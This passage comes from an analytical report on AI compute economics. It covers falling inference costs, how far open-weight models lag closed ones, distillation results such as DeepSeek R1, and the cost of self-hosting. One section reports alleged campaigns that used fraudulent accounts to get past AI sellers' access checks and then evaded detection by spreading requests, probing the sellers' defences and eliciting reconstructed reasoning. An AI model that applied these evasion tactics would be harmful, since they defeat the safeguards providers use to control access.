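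Under their formula, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then narrows. After ten years, the large developer spends about $340 million on a run, and its lead has fallen to about 0.09. With an older estimate of how fast loss falls, the gap would peak after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues expected inference to behave the same way if it can substitute for training compute, as a common model of inference scaling assumes. They were less sure about competitive settings, where a small difference in loss may matter a lot, and about models that learn from their own attempts as well as from human text.

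A year later the three of them and two co-authors narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They showed that whether the small actor catches up depends on how one measures performance. If the score has a ceiling, the gap always closes eventually, because both actors approach the same limit. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

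The same ability can be scored by accuracy or by error rate. Suppose a small actor's model answers 99% of questions correctly and a large actor's answers 99.99%. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but the small actor's model makes 100 times as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues show that the error rate falls by a constant factor each time compute is multiplied by a constant, so if one actor's compute grows faster than another's, the ratio between their error rates keeps growing even as both approach 100% accuracy. But halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.

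Someone who asks single questions will hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.99% reliability, but that difference determines which long jobs a model can complete. If every step has to succeed and one in 1,000 goes wrong, the model has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts. If one in 10,000 goes wrong, it has an even chance of finishing about 6,930.

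Chess engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already run one that beats the world champion, so the extra strength doesn't help someone who only wants to beat human players.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two actors with the same model but different inference budgets. The gap in their benchmark accuracy closes, but the gap in their error rates, measured in orders of magnitude, can remain. In practice, inference has tended to favour the actor with the smaller budget even on scores without a ceiling. Ratings of game-playing programs stop rising as they get more time to think, and METR's time horizons flatten as agents get more tokens.

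Catching up eventually may still be too late. In a winner-take-all contest, even a slightly better model wins every time. With a dangerous capability, the harm may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold. In that case, the convergence that helps small companies also lets many more people cause that harm.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The largest published example of spending on a single problem is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

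If every agent worked the whole time, the total is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent. Ord's hourly rates can't price this time because they are per hour of human work, not per hour that an agent runs. Token prices give a rough estimate. At 50 tokens per second, which Rybin calls a typical speed, an agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour. The table prices those tokens at $5, $40 and $270 per million.

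| Cost of an agent-hour | Cost of the whole run | Share of the large operator's yearly budget | Share of the run the group could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $0.8 million | 0.08% | 13% |
| $7.20 | $6.3 million | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| $48.60 | $42.8 million | 4.3% | 0.2% |

The true cost could fall outside this range. Agents also read, which costs extra, and they may spend part of their time waiting for other software. OpenAI pays for its own chips rather than paying the list price. At any of these rates, the large operator could afford many such runs in a year, while the group could not afford one.

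The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents did start from someone else's idea, the bill does not include the cost of finding that idea.

One successful run also gives only one point on a score curve. Perhaps most of the agents duplicated each other's work and 1,000 would have been enough. At the lowest rate, running 1,000 agents for 88 hours would cost $79,200, which the group could just afford. But if a run of that size succeeded only one time in ten, the cost-of-pass would be $792,000, the same as for the full run, and the group could afford only one try.

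## Estimating how long a costly capability stays costly

The group cannot pay for 10,000 agents today, but may be able to in a few years. The wait depends on the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. That cost has been falling fast. The frontier cost, which is the cost of reaching the best performance available at a given date, has been rising because each new record tends to take more compute than the last. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

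*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that over 2024 and 2025 the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the top-scoring model rose three- to eighteenfold a year. The first trend determines how long a group that can't yet afford a particular result has to wait for it, and the second determines how far behind the frontier the group will still be by then.

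### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues took the cheapest provider's price for each model from Artificial Analysis price lists that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded each model using on three tests: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). This gave the cost of running each model on the whole test.

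They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t

Here t is the date, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer comparing models on those two measures would ignore it.

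| Test | Price points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the software data are consistent with no fall in cost. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because SWE-bench is the only one of the three tests that resembles the long jobs people give to agents.

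The open-weight column matters most to a weight holder. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so Gundlach and colleagues expected competition to keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They attribute the faster fall in prices among all models partly to sellers cutting their profit margins, which doesn't reduce costs for someone who runs the weights. They also divided the open-weight figures by the yearly improvement in chips, about 1.4-fold, which left roughly a threefold gain from better algorithms, including better training data and distillation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a similar figure for chips, a 49% rise in performance per dollar each year since 2023.

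*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the threefold figure for resting on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. But it gives falling inference prices half the weight in its own estimate of how fast efficiency improves, so the criticism is about the figure's precision.

How quickly the cost falls also depends on how high the score is. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the best GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. A plausible reason is that the first model to reach a new record is large and inefficient, which makes its cost easier to reduce. If so, a costly capability gets cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later.

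Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord tracked the cost of reaching about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The token count fell 8.6-fold, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year. The saving came entirely from shorter answers. Similarly, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is much less wordy than that of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

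### Faster and slower estimates

The highest well-supported average rate of decline comes from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. Roodman found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap models, did as well for about 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at about 725-fold. This single example works out to more than 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, so it is a poor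 basis for a forecast.

Epoch AI's older estimates were higher too. In 2025 it reported that prices per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those figures don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and Epoch AI later warned that they were unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had trained on the test questions.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices fell much more slowly. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.67. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the market, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

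Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Zhu averages over all models on sale, including those that are poor value, while Roodman considers only the cheapest way to get a given capability. But even among models above a fixed, fairly high capability level, Zhu's cheapest price per token fell only about 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the difference could come from models using fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example, where the price per token rose.

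Zhu tried to check this by calculating the cost per finished task, but the result was consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest routes.

Roodman's approach fits someone who wants one result and will switch to whichever model produces it most cheaply. A company that is tied to one supplier, or that needs a model for many purposes, may see something closer to Zhu's figure.

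### How far open weights trail

A weight holder can't use a capability until it has weights that are good enough. The open-closed lag measures that wait. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open model and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score.

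By 3 December the lag was 93 days, since no better open model had come out. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next strong release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, which matters to organisations that can't use Chinese models. Earlier flagships were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they came out.

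Other broad measures give similar figures. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months based on METR's time horizons, meaning that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could.

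Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the test. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fits a trend line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reaches zero on that date. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not trust the line because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the predicted day comes from a different index by the same firm, but it is closer to the flat average than to zero.

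Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since.

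Developers of open models may train on public test questions, or tune their models until the public scores look good. In that case the private figure is more accurate, and the gap on everyday work could be even wider. But the private figure may also be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private questions may also have reached closed developers.

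Newer tests of particular skills show lags in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills.

Four months is a reasonable assumption for tasks that resemble public benchmarks, and eight months for other tasks. All these figures cover only released closed models, so a developer with a stronger model in-house has a longer lead than they indicate.

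### From a price and a lag to a date

Suppose a result first costs C, an actor can spend B on it, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C / rᵗ. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives log(C/B) / log(r). A weight holder also waits for the open-closed lag L, so the total delay is

T = L + log(C/B) / log(r)

If C is $1 million and B is $1,000, the cost has to fall 1,000-fold, which takes three years at r = 10 and 4.3 years at r = 5. Adding a lag of four months brings the totals to 3.3 and 4.6 years.

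The next table shows the wait for different starting costs and rates, leaving out the lag. The slowest rate is Zhu's and the fastest is Roodman's.

| Yearly fall in cost | First cost is 10 times the budget | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

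An error in the first cost, C, changes the estimated wait relatively little because the formula uses only the logarithm of C. At r = 10, doubling C adds less than four months. Rough estimates of the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run ranged from $0.8 million to $42.8 million, a more than 50-fold difference. If the group spent its whole $100,000 budget on a run like that, it would wait between 11 months and 2.6 years at r = 10, or between 1.3 and 3.8 years at r = 5. These estimates assume that rates from benchmarks hold for research mathematics, which is a big assumption.

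The rate of decline matters much more. A 1,000-fold fall in cost takes 2.8 years at one end of the confidence interval for GPQA Diamond and 7.7 years at the other. At the lower end of the interval for SWE-bench Verified, the cost never falls that far.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

The price studies treat two models as equal if they get the same score, but the cheaper one is often worse at what the test leaves out. GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model in the 725-fold example, costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares them on 23 benchmarks. Luna scores higher on nine, mostly in areas with high economic value, and lower on 14. On a test of recalling details from long documents, it scores 41.3%, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. The price of GPT-5.5's capability has therefore not fallen fivefold for someone who needs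 to work through long case files.

Leaked test questions cause the same error. Zhu found signs that models had seen the questions in six of the benchmarks used to put older and newer models on one scale. Leaving out these six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the estimated yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. Anyone estimating T for a real task should take r from the test that most resembles it, preferably one with secret questions.

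Adding L counts the same months twice, because it assumes that an open model costs C on the day it comes out and only then starts to get cheaper. The price studies measure the decline from when the first closed model reaches the score, and open models are among the cheap ones that bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models made up much of the low- and middle-priced part of the frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held most of the top scores.

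The true delay therefore lies between the longer of the two waits and their sum. If the first cost is ten times the budget, r is 10 and the lag L is eight months, the formula gives 20 months, but the true delay could be as short as 12. In the 1,000-fold case, the correction is only a few months out of more than three years. L does not apply to an actor who is content to use a closed model through its seller.

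List prices include the seller's profit, which a weight holder doesn't pay. If profit is half of the list price, C is half as large, which shortens the wait by 3.6 months at r = 10. Some sellers may charge less than their costs to win customers, in which case C is too low. Neither the size of private discounts nor how it has changed is public, so actual prices may have fallen faster or more slowly than list prices.

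The choice of model changes C far more than the seller's margin does. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave AI agents the same data-analysis tasks and priced the runs at October 2026 list prices. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This 154-fold difference equals 2.2 years of price decline at r = 10. If GLM can do the job, an estimate based on Astra's price will predict a two-year wait for a capability that is already affordable.

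T is the wait for one fixed result, which is enough for an actor who needs nothing better. A competitor also has to consider what the compute holder will be able to do by then. Suppose that the frontier cost triples each year while the cost of any fixed result falls tenfold. A capability that first appears a year later then starts at three times the cost, and the group waits almost six months longer for it. Advances that come a year apart at the frontier reach the group about 18 months apart, so it falls further behind every year even though each result gets cheaper. If the frontier cost rises 18-fold a year, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the advances reach the group 27 months apart.

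These growth rates are rough because the sample has only five to seven record-setting models per test. The effect of spending also differs a lot between tests. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, so much of the progress there came from spending more. The budget made much less difference for mathematics and software. On the mock AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run matched a result that had cost a dollar about three months earlier. A group with a small budget would have kept up fairly well on problems of that kind.

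The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names reinforcement learning directly on user feedback as the expected source of a larger closed lead. Developers with many paying customers have far more of that feedback than developers who give their weights away. If this works, L will grow, and estimates based on the lags of 2025 and 2026 will be too short.

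## Checking whether costly reasoning can be distilled into cheaper weights

Part of the fall in prices comes from distillation, which is training a cheaper model on an expensive one's outputs. The developer pays for the heavy reasoning once, and anyone who later gets the weights has the new model's ability without paying for that reasoning.

### The loop

The process has four steps.

1. Give a model many problems whose answers a computer can check, and let it spend a lot on each one, through long reasoning or many attempts.
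2. Throw away the attempts that fail the check.
3. Train the model, or a smaller one, on the attempts that passed, so that it becomes more likely to find such solutions at the first try.
4. Start again with the improved model and harder problems.

In an example with invented figures, an attempt at a problem costs 10 cents and works 5% of the time, so a solution costs $2 on average. A developer makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 such problems, for $100,000 in total, and can expect at least one correct solution to 99.4% of them. If a model trained on these solutions succeeds on half its attempts, a solution costs 20 cents, and the developer recovers the $100,000 after about 56,000 solutions. Someone who downloads or steals the new weights saves the same $1.80 per solution without having spent the $100,000.

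In Ord's formula for lifetime compute, C ≈ ND + P + dNI, the loop adds to P (later training) once and reduces the compute needed for each of the d answers. This shifts compute from running the model, which a weight holder must do, to training it, which only the developer does. This is Ord's inference-during-training case. Developers can also add the checked solutions to the pre-training text for the next base model. Ord thinks this could restart the growth of pre-training if a shortage of good text was holding it back.

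The loop is a form of iterated distillation and amplification, an idea that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a group led by Thomas Anthony developed independently. Amplification improves a model's answers with extra inference, and distillation then trains a model to do as well without the extra inference. The method doesn't require a computer to check the answers, but checking helps keep a model from learning its own mistakes.

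Ord's example of successful distillation is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which started from random weights. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, searching many possible continuations before every move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. Within 72 hours, the program could win 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s.

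Without any search, the final weights still had a professional-level rating of 3,055, so whoever held them could play that well with very little compute per move. With search, the same weights were rated 2,130 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player in such a matchup wins about one game in 200,000. Distillation greatly improved how well the weights played with little compute, but using more compute per move still brought a large advantage.

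It is less clear how well repeated rounds work for language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no AI company had visibly succeeded with them, and suggested that the gains might level off quickly or that each round might need a larger model. However, OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to make training data for o3. Ruiloba Portilla found that conditions for repeated rounds had become favourable by August 2026, because inference had become much cheaper and models had been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes the best use of training compute. Public data don't show whether any developer is using repeated rounds.

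### DeepSeek's distilled models, by size

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents a single round in detail. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raised a base model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training produced R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek then used R1 to generate 800,000 worked examples and trained six smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning.

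The table gives the results on AIME, MATH (an easier set of mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). It includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning, for comparison.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
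| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest model scores three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, it scores only 33.8%, much worse than GPT-4o. Skill at competition mathematics fitted into 1.5 billion weights far better than knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology did. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the two smallest Qwen models started from versions that Alibaba, their developer, had already specialised in mathematics.

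A small model can also make up some of the difference with more inference. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered each AIME problem 64 times and its most common answer was scored, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. R1 reached 86.7% with the same method. If all the attempts are equally long, the small model's 64 attempts take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1.

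R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the 32-billion-weight model does just 14% less arithmetic per token. The smaller model mainly saves memory, since a computer has to hold about a twentieth as many weights.

DeepSeek also trained small models to reason through reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and this worked much less well. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful gains, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

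Guo and colleagues estimate that, at $2 per chip-hour, creating R1's fine-tuning data cost $10,000, or a little over a cent for each of the 800,000 examples, and the reinforcement learning cost $284,000. These figures exclude the base model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the examples would cost about $4,300 at the same hourly rate. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, three passes over 4 billion tokens take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2,100 hours on a chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With $100,000 a year, the group could afford to copy R1's reasoning into a small model, but the reinforcement learning that produced that reasoning would cost almost three years' budget.

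Distillation originally meant training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model gives to every possible next token, and few sellers reveal these in full. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using only the text R1 produced, so anyone who can buy or collect enough of a model's text can use the same method.

### How much compute distillation saves

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by distilling the leaders' models. Several Chinese developers have about that much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold but doesn't close a tenfold gap. A three- to fivefold saving, for example, would shrink the leaders' advantage from tenfold to about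 two- to threefold.

Epoch AI called this a weak guess. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so it saved at most sixfold in that case. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer weights than the large models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill. On MATH, the models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models with at least hundreds of times the pre-training compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold.

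Epoch AI estimated that the 800,000 R1 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. At $5 per million tokens, 4 billion cost $20,000 and 100 billion cost $500,000. If every token were billed at the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, $40 per million, the totals would be $160,000 and $4 million. The group could afford the 4 billion tokens only at $5 per million. Even $4 million is 0.4% of what the large operator spends on compute in a year.

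Epoch AI asked about developers who want to match the frontier in every capability. A weight holder who needs one skill at a fixed level can manage with much less compute, and someone may have already distilled that skill and published the result.

### What is hard to distil

Broad knowledge suffers most as models shrink. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model with a hundredth of the original's size kept the same range of abilities, and OpenAI's small models often do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts. Ruiloba Portilla cites a possible explanation from Huang and colleagues, that below a critical size a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. A developer can still tune such a model to score well on popular benchmarks, so its scores may overstate its breadth.

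Long tasks are a separate difficulty. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to check. R1 solved 49.2% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, only slightly more than the 42.0% solved by DeepSeek's earlier non-reasoning model, although it doubled that model's score on AIME. The results for the six distilled models cover only short questions and programming puzzles, so they are poor evidence about agents that work for hours. Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects developers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many environments.

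A stronger model can also help a distiller with reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that distillers used Claude to write tens of thousands of training tasks and to grade other models' answers. The trial and error still has to run on the distiller's own chips, so a compute shortage limits reinforcement learning more than it limits fine-tuning on finished text.

R1's examples cost about a cent each. If each success cost $1,000 instead, 800,000 examples would cost $800 million, most of the large operator's yearly budget. Fewer examples may be enough for a narrow skill, but nobody has published a comparable result for reasoning that expensive. OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem produced one proof, which anyone can read, but training a smaller model on that proof alone wouldn't teach it how to find the next one.

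A developer can also keep its strongest model in-house or sell access only to selected customers. Outsiders then have no outputs to learn from, while the developer can still distil the model for its own use.

### The accusations and the joint advisory

Leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but they dispute competitors' right to do so without permission. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell access to in China. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through technical records of the requests, some of which pointed to particular researchers or senior staff.

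The next table converts Anthropic's counts into tokens with the figure that Epoch AI used for MiniMax, 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | agents, programming, data analysis |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | programming by agents, use of tools |

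DeepSeek's total is smaller than the set of examples it had made with R1, so Claude's outputs can't have been the main source of that set. MiniMax's total is large enough to matter a good deal. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to the online journal Just Security.

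On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

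The advisory names the models each company allegedly used but gives little that would let an outsider check the claim about the core of the strategy. Some details also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1. The original R1 therefore could not have learned from them, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have.

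The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. Even 100 billion tokens at $5 per million would add $500,000, less than a tenth of that figure. The main omission is the far larger sum that American companies spent developing the models DeepSeek allegedly copied.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. The spokesperson said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused the United States of protecting a monopoly in computing power, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

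The two governments' accounts are partly compatible, since a common technique can still break a seller's terms of use. In its paper, DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs to the pre-training data, but acknowledges that the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), a more independent source, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, but not that Chinese progress mainly depends on it.

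Anthropic argues that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, so export controls also limit distillation, while China's government draws the opposite conclusion about chips. By the rough estimate above, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2,100 chip-hours, so controls are unlikely to prevent it. Anthropic's argument is stronger for frontier-sized models and for the reinforcement learning that long agentic work needs.

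### What sellers can do about it

Sellers can check more carefully who their customers are and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend watching for unusually heavy use and comparing records between model developers and cloud companies to detect campaigns spread over several services. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. Anthropic is developing safeguards of this kind that are meant not to make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

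Small campaigns are hard to spot by volume. If 800,000 requests are spread over 24,000 accounts, each account sends about 33, fewer than many ordinary customers send. Sellers therefore have to recognise distillation from the content and timing of requests. Distillers respond by mixing their requests with other customers' traffic and testing the quality of answers to detect defences. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

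A seller can also show customers only the final answer and keep the reasoning private. Distillers have tried to work around this by asking Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. The reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning but can still be useful training material.

Anyone can run an open-weight model without an account check, collect its reasoning and train another model on it, subject to its licence. Once a developer has distilled a closed model and released the weights, the original seller's defences no longer protect the abilities those weights contain.

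### Who gains, and after how long

Compute holders pay for the expensive reasoning and get to use its results first. Copying can start almost at once. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Collecting enough examples, training a model on them and releasing the weights takes longer. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Claude Fable 5. If so, distillation may help explain why the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came out only 64 days after a closed model reached the same score.

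The open-closed lag and the yearly fall in costs already reflect past distillation, so someone who estimates a wait from them should not subtract more time because distillation is possible. An adjustment makes sense only if distillation is likely to work better or worse than it has so far. It would work worse if sellers kept more models in-house or if more of the progress came from reinforcement learning on long jobs.

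The large operator can distil its own compute-intensive reasoning before anyone else, then serve many more customers with the same chips. If it releases the weights, the group can fine-tune them for a particular job, and the person can download a version small enough to run at home. Both gain most on short problems with checkable answers, where a small model can keep most of the original's skill. On long agentic jobs, a weight holder will probably have to wait until a developer with enough chips has done the reinforcement learning and published the weights. If the developer never sells access to the model that did the reasoning, weight holders have no outputs to copy and must wait for another developer to reach the same level independently.

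## Costing an open-weight model: running it alone or through a cloud host

A user of an open-weight model can run it alone on chips they rent or buy, or pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access by the token. For a large model with a single user, running it alone can cost about fifty times as much per token as paying a host.

### Why sharing a server saves so much

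Most of the large open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, so each token uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, or 3.7%, according to *Kimi K3*, a profile by the AI chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

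A mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-120b has to keep all its weights in memory, because the next token may need different experts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies that adopt AI, therefore calculates the number of chips from a model's total weights and the speed from the weights used for each token. Someone who runs such a model alone pays for enough memory to hold all the weights but uses only a few per cent of it at any moment.

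Hosts spread that cost by batching, or processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip must read the active weights from memory, and with one user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. If 64 users are waiting, the chip can read the weights once and do the arithmetic for all 64. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single user on Nvidia's B300 chips got 216 tokens a second. With 64 users on the older B200, each got 40, but together they got 2,560, about 12 times as much. They also waited about four seconds for an answer to begin, instead of a third of a second.

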